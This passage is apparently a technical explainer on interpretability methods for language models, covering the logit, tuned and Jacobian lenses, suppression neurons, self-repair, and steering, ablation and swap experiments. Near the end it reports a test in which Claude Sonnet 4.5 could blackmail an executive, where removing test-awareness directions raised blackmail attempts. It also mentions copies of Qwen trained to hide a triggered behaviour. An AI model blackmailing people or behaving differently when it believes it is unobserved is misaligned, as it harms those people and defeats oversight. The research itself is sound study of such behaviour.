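In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) extended projection to all of a model's weight matrices. Projecting a neuron's input vector gives the tokens that should activate the neuron. They combined each attention head's matrices into two tables, each with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. A high entry for a pair of tokens means, in one table, that the head at the first token should attend to the second and, in the other, that attending to the first token should raise the second token's score. For GPT-2, each table has about 2.5 billion entries, so people read only the largest entries.

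All of this assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the vocabulary. To test this, Dar and colleagues took a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used the vocabulary to translate its weights into the coordinates of a second model that had never learned the task. The combined model reached 70% accuracy in only 30% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. Even so, some of the information in the weights evidently survives translation into words.

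### Neurons that push words down

A neuron's top tokens can look like noise when its main effect is on the tokens at the bottom of the ranking. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) gives an example from layer 23 of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The neuron's four highest-scoring tokens are "iller", "rello", "LC" and "etz", and its four lowest are "lie", "lies", "lying" and "Lie".

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) searched for such neurons automatically in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared each output vector with every token's row and examined the distribution of scores. For most neurons, this distribution is roughly a bell curve. A neuron that singles out a small set of words has a few extreme scores, which a statistic called kurtosis detects. A second statistic, skew, shows whether those scores are positive, as in prediction neurons, or negative,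 as in suppression neurons. A third type, partition neurons, raises one large part of the vocabulary and lowers the rest.

One suppression neuron lowered the scores of whole numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are mostly years. Other neurons raised or lowered the scores of second-person pronouns or single digits. The team found these types in copies of GPT-2 trained from different random starting points. Suppression neurons were typically in later layers than prediction neurons. The team also found neurons that change the model's confidence without favouring particular words, which would not show up in a list of the tokens each neuron raises or lowers most.

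It is less clear how much suppression matters for ordinary predictions. Geva and colleagues concluded in 2022 that feed-forward layers work mainly by promotion. They looked at the ten most influential neurons in a layer whenever a token rose to first place or lost it. In a 24-layer GPT-2, these neurons gave an average score of 1.3 to tokens that rose to first place and 0.1 to tokens that lost it, so the losing tokens were overtaken rather than pushed down. In the last two layers, however, some neurons strongly lowered the leading token's score. The suppression neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were also in late layers.

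Oskin looked for components that lower the score of a specific competing word. For each model, he tested a hundred pairs of positions where the last four tokens were the same but the model confidently predicted different words. In at least 95% of pairs, the components together still raised the score of the word that lost at a given position. Removing the eight components that lowered its score most made it win in only 8–26% of pairs, and the same would have happened with any other word. In these models, losing words mostly lost because the components raised the winner's score more.

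A model may answer wrongly even when its hidden states contain the right answer. Datta and colleagues asked small open models, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, how many times a letter appears in a word. The correct answer was always 1, 2 or 3, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Yet in most layers, a simple classifier could read the right count from the hidden state at the word's last token more than 80% of the time.

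The team then used the logit lens on about a hundred wrong answers per model to see where the right count lost ground. They measured how much probability each late component shifted away from it:

| Component | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| MLP in the second-to-last layer | 4% | negligible |
| Attention heads in the last layer | 9% | 0.2% |
| MLP in the last layer | 8% | 7.5% |

Copying the output of one late head in Qwen from a prompt that the model answered correctly into an altered prompt reduced support for the right answer instead of increasing it. Larger models (up to 9 billion parameters) and versions trained to follow instructions showed the same pattern.

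The late layers clearly move these models towards the wrong answer, but the evidence doesn't establish that they suppress a correct one. The measure was the gap between the probability of the model's answer and that of the right answer, which also grows if a component only promotes the wrong answer. Qwen nearly always answered "1", so its last layers may favour "1" whatever the true count. Looking only at wrong answers also selects for cases where late components push the model towards an error. Measuring each component's contribution to "1", "2" and "3" separately, on right answers as well as wrong ones, would show which explanation holds.

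### When later layers erase what earlier ones wrote

Even a correct share can misrepresent a component's role. Suppose a head adds 2 to the logit for "cat", and a later head subtracts 1.8 in response. Attribution gives the first head a share of 2, but removing it would lower the logit by only 0.2, because the later head would no longer subtract 1.8.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a case of this in a model with four layers. To follow a head's output through the network, they calculated how much of it was still in the stream:

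projection ratio = (stream · output) / (output · output).

A ratio of 1 means that all of the output is still present, and a ratio of 0 means that none of it is. For one head in the first layer, the ratio stayed close to 1 through the second layer, then dropped to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of those eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head and together removed about 91% of its output.

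A drop could also be a coincidence, if later heads write in the opposite direction regardless of the first head's output. To test this, the team subtracted the first head's output from the information that the six heads carry over, and left everything else unchanged. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure was a response to what the first head had written.

They next wrote prompts on which attribution would give the wrong answer. The model completed one of them, "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", with "bottom". Attribution credited the early head with a large share of "bottom"'s lead over "top". But when they fed that head unrelated text instead, its share hardly changed, so it could not have been using the prompt to choose between the two words. Doing the same to other heads with high attribution greatly changed their shares.

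A component with a large share can be checked in two ways. Changing its input shows whether the share depends on the text, and the projection ratio shows whether its output is still present at the end of the model. If later components erase the output, their shares should be added to the original component's share before interpreting the result. In the four-layer model, the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the early head's apparent contribution on average.

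The example concerns a single head in a very small model, but McGrath and colleagues saw related behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model. Its late MLPs tended to lower the leading token's score, and lowered it less after the team removed an attention layer that supported that token.

### When other components make up for a removal

The obvious way to check a share is ablation, which means removing a component or replacing its output and measuring how much the answer suffers. But later components can react to the removal and restore part of the score. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* measures this as

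self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect.

If a head directly adds 0.5 to a token's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Ablation alone would understate the head's direct contribution by more than half.

McGrath and colleagues called this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that regrows its heads. When they replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt, a later attention layer often raised the answer's score more than before, and the late MLPs lowered it less. These changes restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers, where the effect was strongest. The model compensated even though its training never switched off parts of the network at random, which an earlier proposal had given as the reason models learn to do this.

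*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* extended the test from whole layers to single heads and from factual statements to ordinary text. It found self-repair in several families of models, but the amount varied greatly from token to token, and removing a head sometimes even raised the answer's score. Part of the effect came from the final normalisation and part from a few neurons that had been opposing the head. In Llama-7B, the most important of these neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. The neurons involved varied with the text, and the paper concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

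Ahmad and colleagues argue that the compensating components oppose the removed component all along, rather than switching on in response to damage. Removing it takes away what they were reacting to. Ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two accounts because it compares only two states, with the component and without it. The team therefore varied the signal gradually.

They gave four models pairs of true and false statements that differed in one detail and asked whether each was true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the final preference for "true" or "false". The team set these core neurons to a dose λ, where 1 is their normal value, −1 is their value on the opposite statement and 0 is halfway between. If later components switch on only once the signal is lost, their effect should stay flat at first and then jump. If they always react in proportion,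 it should follow a straight line:

effect = own + γ × λ.

For example, if own is 0.5 and γ is −1, the component subtracts 0.5 from the right answer's score at the normal dose of 1. At a dose of 0, it adds 0.5, which looks like a rescue even though the component has not changed.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 worked against the core neurons and 16 worked with them. The team fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used them to predict the effects at ½ and −½. The predictions explained 65–91% of the variation, depending on the model. On a different task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test followed the same rule, and all seven had opposing effects.

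This is good evidence that much of what looks like repair is opposition that was already there. The claim of a single explanation has weaker support, because the main experiment used one kind of question and only components whose token lists included words about truth or falsity. Normalisation also explained at most 4.5% of the compensation the team checked, far less than in the earlier work on single heads.

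The dose experiment also shows why different kinds of ablation can give different results. Setting a neuron to zero may not remove its signal, because zero may be far from the halfway point between the two statements. The resulting dose varies from prompt to prompt and can fall outside the neuron's normal range.

Researchers can check for self-repair by measuring both the direct and the total effect of each removal. Comparing each later component's contribution to the word's score before and after the removal then shows where the difference between the two effects comes from. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* also recommends either freezing the normalisation or not replacing outputs with zeros, to keep the model closer to its usual states.

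Direct and total effects sometimes nearly agree. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied a head that continues sequences, for example from "Monday" to "Tuesday", and sorted the head's helpful effects by type. Such sequences made up 33% by direct effect and 30% by total effect, while copying made up 11% and 6%. In Oskin's GPT-2-style model, by contrast, removing the strongest contributors lowered the predicted token's logit by only 42–50% of the sum of their shares.

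## Correcting for the change of coordinates between layers

The logit lens treats a hidden state from layer 10 as if it were already at the end of the network, but the layers in between can still change what each direction represents. In the toy model, the third number of the stream initially stores "dog" in a form that the unembedding matrix cannot decode. The late neuron then turns that number into support for "dog".

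A transformer's design allows the coordinates to change between layers. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) explain in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that each layer can store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and that only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding matrix.

Belrose and colleagues measured the drift in Pythia-12B by comparing how the numbers in the hidden state vary together at each pair of layers. Two dimensions with extreme values dominated the comparison from layer 4 onwards. Once the team removed them, the similarity between layers fell smoothly with the distance between them. The pattern often changed sharply at the final layer, whose coordinates the logit lens assumes.

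The two main corrections both multiply the hidden state by a matrix before applying the model's last step. The tuned lens uses the matrix that best predicts the model's final output. The Jacobian lens uses a matrix that describes how small changes to the hidden state affect the final layer's hidden state.

### Training a correction: the tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens from the logit lens in two steps. To make up for what the remaining layers add in every text, the team first added a learned vector b to the hidden state. This corrects a shift but not a rotation or a stretch, so they also multiplied the state by a learned matrix A:

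tuned(h) = softmax(W · norm(A h + b)).

Each layer has its own A and b, while W and the rest of the model stay fixed. Reusing W greatly reduces the number of parameters to train. For GPT-2 small, A has about 590,000 entries (768 × 768), while a new unembedding matrix for each layer would have 38.6 million. The team also found that such matrices took longer to train and often gave worse predictions.

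A starts as the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. The training procedure then runs the model on ordinary text and adjusts A and b to reduce the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final prediction. This took only 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each. Because the target is the model's own prediction rather than the actual next word, training doesn't push the lens to learn facts about the text that the model hasn't learned.

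The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in all the model families the team tested, and was much less biased towards particular words. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave plausible predictions in the many layers where the logit lens gave none. The matrix for one layer also worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy, and the loss was larger when the two layers' hidden states varied in less similar ways.

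A lens can also still work after the model has had some further training. The team trained a lens on LLaMA-13B and applied it to Vicuna-13B, a chat model made from LLaMA. On general text, its KL divergence from Vicuna's output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

To check whether the lens used the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions that most influenced the lens's output and removed them from the model's hidden states. Removing these directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too. The lens therefore doesn't rely only on incidental patterns, but the test doesn't show that the word it produces at a layer is one the model uses there.

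### Averaging derivatives: the Jacobian lens

In July 2026, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a correction that does not involve fitting the model's predictions. It is based on how the final stream responds to a tiny change in a hidden state. A slight change to one number in the state at position t passes through the remaining layers and alters the final stream at t and, through attention, at later positions. The rates of change for every pair of numbers, one from the hidden state and one from the final stream, form a matrix called the Jacobian.

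The Jacobian differs from text to text because the layers are non-linear. The team averaged it over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, over every position t, and over every position t′ from t onwards:

J = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h(t), for t′ ≥ t.

Each layer has its own J, and the readout is

J-lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h)).

If J is the identity matrix, this lens is the logit lens. Near the output, few layers remain to alter the state, so the two lenses give nearly the same results.

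The toy model shows what the average gains and loses. Once the third number passes 2, the late neuron becomes active and raises dog's score by 2 for each further unit. Below 2, small changes to the third number do nothing. If the neuron is active in a quarter of texts, the average rate is 0.5, so the J-lens adds half of the third number to dog's score:

| Early state | Logit lens (cat, dog) | J-lens (cat, dog) | Actual final scores (cat, dog) |
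|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 3) | 1, 0 | 1, 1.5 | 1, 2 |
| (0.5, 0, 1.5) | 0.5, 0 | 0.5, 0.75 | 0.5, 0 |

In the top row, the J-lens correctly predicts "dog", while the logit lens predicts "cat". In the bottom row, the neuron is inactive and the J-lens is wrong, because it uses the same matrix for every text, whether or not the neuron is active.

Computing J takes one backward pass, the procedure that calculates derivatives during training, for every number in the stream and every text. After that, each reading takes one matrix multiplication per layer. By default, the team measured the effect on the second-to-last layer, because including the last one sometimes made readings noisier. According to Petrowitsch and colleagues, the released code also sums the effects on later positions instead of averaging them, and skips the first 16 positions of each text, where hidden states have unusual statistics.

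The Anthropic team tried several other versions, such as holding attention weights fixed or taking medians instead of means, and got fairly consistent results. But counting effects on later positions seems to matter. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work for *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) and noted that versions limited to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. He attributes this to models often looking up information before they need it. A model that reads "Michael Jordan" may retrieve "basketball" even though that word is unlikely to come next, and a lens that counts effects on later words is more likely to detect it.

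Multiplying W by J gives one direction per token, called a J-lens vector. The team uses "J-space" for the set of hidden states that can be built from a few of these vectors, usually no more than 25, with non-negative weights.

### Predicting the answer and tracing an influence

The two corrections can disagree even when both are working as intended. Suppose no later layer in the toy model uses the third number, but the number is high in texts about pets, where the final prediction is usually "dog" for other reasons. A tuned lens will learn to treat a high third number as evidence for "dog" because this improves its predictions. The J-lens will give the number no weight because changing it doesn't affect the model's output.

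Nanda makes a similar distinction. Fitting a matrix to outputs finds whatever usually accompanies a state by the end of the network, including conclusions that later layers have yet to compute. The derivative measures the effect of a change too small to trigger most of that later computation, so it stays closer to what the state contains now.

Stein's lemma implies that fitting and averaging would give the same matrix if hidden states followed a bell-curve (Gaussian) distribution and the final stream depended on nothing else. The average derivative would then equal the best straight-line fit from the hidden state to the final stream. Neither condition holds. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that a few numbers in a hidden state can be orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The final stream also depends on the other positions in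 the text, so a hidden state can be correlated with an outcome without causing it.

The Anthropic team compared the lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, the model had to think of Mars before answering "red". As depth increased, the J-lens's top token went from "color" to "Mars" to "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% of the way through the network onwards, presumably because it had learned that such states usually lead to "red". That prediction is correct, but it doesn't show the step through Mars. The logit lens gave only fragments such as "vah" and "valea" until 58% of the way through, but it also found "Mars" and "red" after that.

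A larger comparison used six sets of prompts, covering two-step factual questions, associations, translation, arithmetic, rhyme planning and misspelled words. Each prompt required an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output, and the test was how high each lens ranked that concept at its best layer. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens by a modest margin on factual questions and associations and by a substantial one on the rest. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was only a full stop or a line break.

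This is good evidence that the J-lens is better at finding an intermediate concept when one is present. But the researchers knew which word to look for, and every concept was a single token. The score doesn't measure how often the lens suggests a concept the model isn't using, which matters to anyone reading the lens's output without knowing the answer.

The ranking reverses when the lenses are used to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens did best at every depth, as expected from its training. The J-lens did worst, with a higher KL divergence than even the logit lens through most of the network. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues regard the J-lens's poor result as an advantage, because a lens that shows the output early will tend to miss the steps that lead to it.

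They also found that the tuned lens can predict well without using the hidden state. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the lens's matrix was close to the identity, and the lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from the fixed offset b, which is the same for every text. This adds to the doubt about whether the common words Gupta and colleagues saw in early layers were the model's predictions.

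The J-lens also changes the meaning of a single component's token list. Multiplying the component's output vector by J before applying the unembedding matrix adds an estimate of the component's indirect effects, including those on later words. The estimate is an average over many texts and holds only for small changes, so it can't replace measuring the total effect on a particular text. But it can give a useful list for a component with no direct effect on the output probabilities, such as one that writes (0, 0, 3) in the toy model.

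### Where the readings make sense

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues found that J-lens readings of Sonnet 4.5 are mostly legible between about 38% and 92% of the way through the network. They compared the three lenses across depth:

| Depth | J-lens | Logit lens | Tuned lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | Noise | Noise | Mostly its fixed offset |
| 38–58% | Begins to show intermediate steps | Mostly noise | Eventual output |
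| 62–92% | Intermediate steps | Increasingly like the J-lens | Eventual output |
| Last few layers | Next token | Next token | Next token |

Several measurements change at roughly the same depths. About 38% of the way through the layers, the scores in a reading start to concentrate on a few tokens instead of spreading out like noise, and the top token starts to stay the same across neighbouring positions. In the last few layers, the top token again changes from one position to the next, and its agreement with the model's actual prediction rises steeply.

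In one experiment, the team asked the model to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". After the model had written "crook", the J-lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the final layers. Another Anthropic model, Opus 4.5, had to compute (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens ranked 21 first at around 71% of the model's depth, 42 roughly eight percentage points later, and the answer, 49, only in the final layers.

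These percentages are only approximate boundaries. The team chose the upper one after looking at the measurements, without an independent definition of where intermediate work ends. The next token also sometimes appears in the middle layers.

The lower boundary could be a limit of the lens rather than of the model, because the average Jacobian must span more layers when it starts earlier. To test for a change there without the lens, the team blended the input vectors of two country names in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In early layers, the hidden state moved gradually from one country's state to the other's as the blend changed. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed close to one country's state, then switched sharply to the other's. The model does change at that depth, but early layers could still hold concepts in a form that the J-lens cannot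 read.

### Repeating the work on open models

Before the paper came out, Nanda worked with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia to repeat part of the study on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. They averaged Jacobians over only 25 texts of 128 tokens and skipped the first four positions. They also wrote new test questions to suit the model. They compared the J-lens reading of each intermediate concept with a logit-lens reading, and with J-lens readings of the answer and the concept's Chinese name.

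The results for translation and misspelled words held up. Scores for associations looked poor, but the test accepted only one correct word. Nanda found related words high in the lists and judged the associations a success. Asking the model to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The layers again fell into bands, though less cleanly, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 had one.

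The tests of rhyme planning and arithmetic failed, though Nanda thought that experimental error or a weaker model could explain this. The results for two-step factual questions were ambiguous, because intervening on the direction for the answer worked better than intervening on the direction for the intermediate concept. He suspected that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. With such pairs, a reading of "France" may partly be a reading of "Paris".

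The replication also found a pattern on ambiguous text, such as a line of verse with no context, that the original study had not reported. The J-lens often gave Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" or "this sentence", followed shortly by "song" or "poem". These tokens appeared less often once the prompt made the meaning clear. Qwen's vocabulary contains whole Chinese phrases as single tokens. A model with an English vocabulary might represent the same idea, but the J-lens could not show it because no single token would express it.

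A small sample of texts seems to be enough to fit a lens to a large model. On Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens beat the other two lenses with as few as 10 texts, and more texts improved it only modestly. Nanda's group fitted a lens to Qwen3.5-397B-A17B with four texts in about an hour on eight processors. It appeared to do reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly.

### A failed replication on GPT-2

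*J-Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* (2026), a forum post by a newcomer to the field, reports that the J-lens performed worse than the logit lens in all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 medium, it was worse in 22 of 23 layers and almost tied in the other. The author fitted the J-lens on 30 texts, then checked how high each lens ranked the model's actual top prediction on 60 new prompts. In GPT-2 small, the logit lens usually ranked it between 1st and 43rd. The J-lens ranked it in the thousands in early layers, and between about 5th and 38th only in the last two.

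The small sample probably isn't the main explanation, since using 150 texts gave nearly the same result and much larger models had needed fewer. The choice of test matters more, since the Anthropic team's original study also found the J-lens to be the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. In addition, the logit lens works unusually well in GPT-2.

The post's second test is harder to explain away. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens was 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens on each of the next five words, even though a lens that averages over later positions might be expected to do better on later words. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was about 5 nats for the nearest word and about 7 for the others. This is evidence against using the J-lens to forecast text in these models. Neither test looked for unspoken intermediate concepts, so the post leaves open whether the J-lens can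 find them in GPT-2.

The first few positions of each text had a large effect on the fit. Skipping the first 16 improved the average rank in early layers from 8,320 to 1,937, and skipping 32 improved it to 408. The J-lens still did worse in every layer, but the number of skipped positions is worth checking when fitting one to a small model.

The post also examined another forum user's objection that J-lens readings partly reflect how common each token is. Both lenses include the bias in GPT-2's final normalisation, which favours common words. The post measured a correlation of 0.656 between this bias and the logarithm of a token's frequency. After the author removed the bias, the correct token's rank in the first layer worsened from 43 to 910 for the logit lens and from 2,759 to 40,992 for the J-lens. The bias had improved the results of both lenses, but the logit lens still ranked the correct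 token higher than the J-lens did after the bias was removed.

A further experiment showed how badly next-token tests can mislead. Keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J made the J-lens beat the logit lens in 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens came top across all 60 prompts, and all were filler such as commas and spaces. These predictions score well on next-token tests because the right answer is often a common token. The Anthropic team's search for intermediate concepts is less exposed to the problem, since a lens that lists only filler can't find a concept such as "Mars".

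### What averaging keeps and what it cancels

An average of many Jacobians doesn't have to resemble any one of them. Ostrow and colleagues compared individual and average Jacobians halfway through four open models and found that their main properties could differ greatly. They then worked out which directions survive the averaging. Suppose three directions each change dog's score by 4, up or down, at the next two positions of two texts:

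| Direction | Text 1 | Text 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4, +4 | +4, +4 | 4 |
| B | +4, −4 | +4, −4 | 0 |
| C | +4, +4 | −4, −4 | 0 |

All three have equally large effects in every text, but only A remains in the average. B cancels between positions and C cancels between texts. In general, for a direction v,

size of J v = average size of the effect × consistency across positions × consistency across texts.

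Each consistency score lies between 0 and 1. The J-lens therefore favours information that stays relevant for many words and has the same effect wherever it appears, such as the topic of a document. It tends to miss information that changes from word to word, such as parts of speech, and information whose effect depends on an earlier instruction. This fits the citrus experiment, where the model had to maintain one idea throughout a sentence.

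Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory by training small two-layer transformers to predict sequences generated by three hidden variables. When the variables differed only in how long they persisted, the J-lens ranked the most persistent one first, as predicted. When they differed in how fast they rotated through their values, the ranking matched the theory in every run for one layer and all but one for the other. The team also designed versions of the lens that pick out fast-changing information by weighting positions in a repeating pattern, but tried these only on the small transformers.

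In the open models, the directions that the J-lens favoured most were more consistent on new text than random directions were. However, this analysis covers the strongest directions of J as a whole, and each token's J-lens vector is a mixture of many of them. The analysis shows what kind of information the lens favours, but not whether a given word in a reading is correct.

Petrowitsch and colleagues found a practical drawback in a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B. They trained copies of the model to hide a behaviour that a secret trigger switches on, such as talking about whales. To find out what the training had changed, they took the main directions in which each layer's weights had moved and read them with different lenses. The J-lens gave the telltale words a better median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely helped when they combined all the layers into one list, because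 it raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them. For the whale model, the best rank of any whale-related word was:

| Lens | Median over layers | All layers combined |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 48 | 28 |
| J-lens | 7 | 43 |
| J++-lens | 2.5 | 1 |

The J++-lens, a refinement by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, sorts hidden states into eight groups, averages the Jacobian within each group and combines the eight averages. It weights the averages to best reveal known intermediate concepts in a set of practice questions, so groups with incoherent readings get small or even negative weights. A modified backward pass also reduces noise. The J++-lens ranked the telltale words higher than the logit lens did in all 12 settings. Unlike the J-lens, it requires questions with known intermediate steps, and the choice of questions could affect what it finds.

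### Concepts without a token of their own

Every lens that ends with the unembedding matrix can only output a list of tokens. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that could blackmail an executive, the J-lens showed "black" and "ext", presumably the beginnings of "blackmail" and "extortion". A reader has to guess the rest of each word. The list also doesn't show how its words relate to one another, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues warn that some readings make no sense, for reasons they haven't established.

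Their "template lens" adds directions for about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, another model writes short passages that lead up to it without using it. The team averages the hidden states at the end of these passages, then adjusts the average to emphasize what distinguishes the word from the others. The template lens read "blackmail" directly. It also found intermediate concepts of up to four tokens about as reliably as single-token ones, whereas the J-lens got much worse as the words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, because it too learns from what usually precedes a word.

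An "oracle lens" goes further by producing short phrases. It needs two additional trained models, and the team built it only for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When a user described taking a dangerous amount of acetaminophen, the lens produced phrases including "this dosage be toxic" before Haiku began to reply.

### Choosing a lens

The tuned lens is the best choice for finding how early the final prediction becomes predictable. Its readings need to be compared with the prediction from the offset b alone, since in early layers they may come almost entirely from the offset.

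The J-lens has the strongest evidence for reading intermediate steps that the model does not write out, at least in large recent models. The logit lens finds much of the same content in later layers and needs no fitting, so it is an easy first check. There is no good reason yet to prefer the J-lens for GPT-2.

The plain unembedding matrix is the right way to measure a component's direct contribution to a word's score, because any correction mixes in the effects of later layers. If the J-lens gives a very different list of words for the same component, the component may influence the output mainly through those layers.

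Nanda thinks the J-lens is clearly useful for suggesting hypotheses about what a model is doing, but less so for confirming them. He would like more data on how often it gives false positives.

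## Testing whether the words read out are used

A lens can show the word "spider" inside a model that does not use it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this possibility to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it.

The risk is greatest when the reader already knows which word to expect. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, applied the J-lens to the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b after the words "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22–24, then "legs" and "claws" replaced it at layer 25. "Spider" is closely associated with webs, so it might appear in the list even if no later step depended on it, although the sequence looks like a chain of reasoning. To test whether the model uses the concept, researchers have to change it inside the model and see whether the answer changes to match.

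The J-lens needs this test too, because a direction that matters on average may do nothing in a particular prompt.

### Three ways to edit a hidden state

Every lens gives one direction per token at each layer, as with the J-lens vectors. Call the direction v and the hidden state h.

Steering adds some amount α of the direction to the state:

h′ = h + α v.

Ablation removes whatever the state already has along the direction:

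h′ = h − (h·v / v·v) v.

Steering tests whether adding a concept is enough to change the output, and ablation tests whether the output depends on it. Either edit may change the output merely by damaging the model's internal state, so researchers also make edits of the same size in random directions. If these disrupt the output as much, the effect isn't specific to the concept.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* used this kind of control when removing the ten most active J-lens directions at every position in a band of layers. It left in place the direction for any token among the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the edit would not simply block the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answered almost all of a set of two-step questions correctly, but almost none when the band was widest. In another test, the same kind of ablation made the model's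 descriptions of its own experience more mechanical, while control edits of matched size left them almost unchanged.

A swap is more precise. It exchanges the amounts of two concepts in the state and leaves everything else alone. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the source direction (spider) and the target direction (ant). Then

c = V†h and h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V† is the pseudoinverse of V, c holds the amounts of the two directions in h, and σ exchanges those two amounts.

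Suppose the spider direction is (1, 0, 0), the ant direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the state is (3.6, 0.8, 2). The state is 3 times the spider direction plus 1 times the ant direction, which gives (3.6, 0.8, 0), plus a remainder of (0, 0, 2). The swap exchanges the 3 and the 1 and leaves the remainder unchanged, so the state becomes (2.8, 2.4, 2).

The pseudoinverse is necessary because the two directions overlap. Multiplying the state by each direction separately gives scores of 3.6 for spider and 2.8 for ant, which greatly overstates how much ant is present. Ablating the spider direction would also lower the ant score from 2.8 to 0.64 because of the overlap.

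A swap should also produce a particular new answer. Damage to the state might stop a model from answering "8" to a question about spiders, but it would rarely make the model answer "6". Checking for the expected answer therefore partly controls for damage, as random directions do for ablation, although it does so less well when there are only two possible answers.

The Anthropic team usually made the same swap at every token position and across a band of middle layers. Editing a single position could leave the original concept at other positions, where later attention heads could still attend to it.

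### From spider to ant

In the simplest experiment, the team asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, "Soccer" ranked high in the J-lens list, and the model answered "Soccer". When the team swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby", so the directions behind the list affected the answer. But the swap could have worked by making the model more likely to say "Rugby", which is how a plain reading of the token list would explain the result.

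In the spider example, the prompt was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and the model's top answer was "8". "Spider" appeared in the J-lens lists of the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the spider direction for the ant direction, the top answer changed to "6". If the ant direction had worked by making the word "ant" more likely, the model should have answered "ant". Instead, later layers used the edited concept to produce the number of legs an ant has.

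The label "ant" correctly describes what the swap put into the state, but it would be a misleading description of how the output probabilities changed, because the token whose probability rose most was "6".

Steering gives similar evidence. The team told the model that a thought might have been planted in its activations, added the "lightning" direction throughout the user's message, and asked what the model had detected. The model did not say "lightning" until the point in its reply where it had to identify the thought. The team tested 100 concepts, and the model reported the added concept in most trials.

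Swaps also changed the output in other kinds of task. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big", and the J-lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers. Swapping these for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long". Swapping a planned rhyme also changed an earlier word in the line.

In another task, the model had last chosen option A, learned that the outcome had made it either happy or sad, and had to decide whether to choose A again. At the end of the prompt, the J-lens showed words such as "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Swapping these concepts changed the model's answer from A to B in the happy version and from B to A in the sad one. Because there were only two options, a flipped answer is weaker evidence than the change from 8 to 6. But the answer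 flipped in both directions, and the model was not about to say either "repeat" or "switch".

Edits made while a model writes a long reply are harder to interpret than swaps on single answers. In the blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5, the team ablated about thirty directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of runs in which the model's reasoning identified the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180 runs.

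Neel Nanda suggests another explanation in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues. The ablation may only have stopped the model from writing words like "fake", and the absence of those words could then have changed what it wrote next. He still expects some real effect, because the unedited model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it did not mention a test.

### Fifty two-step questions

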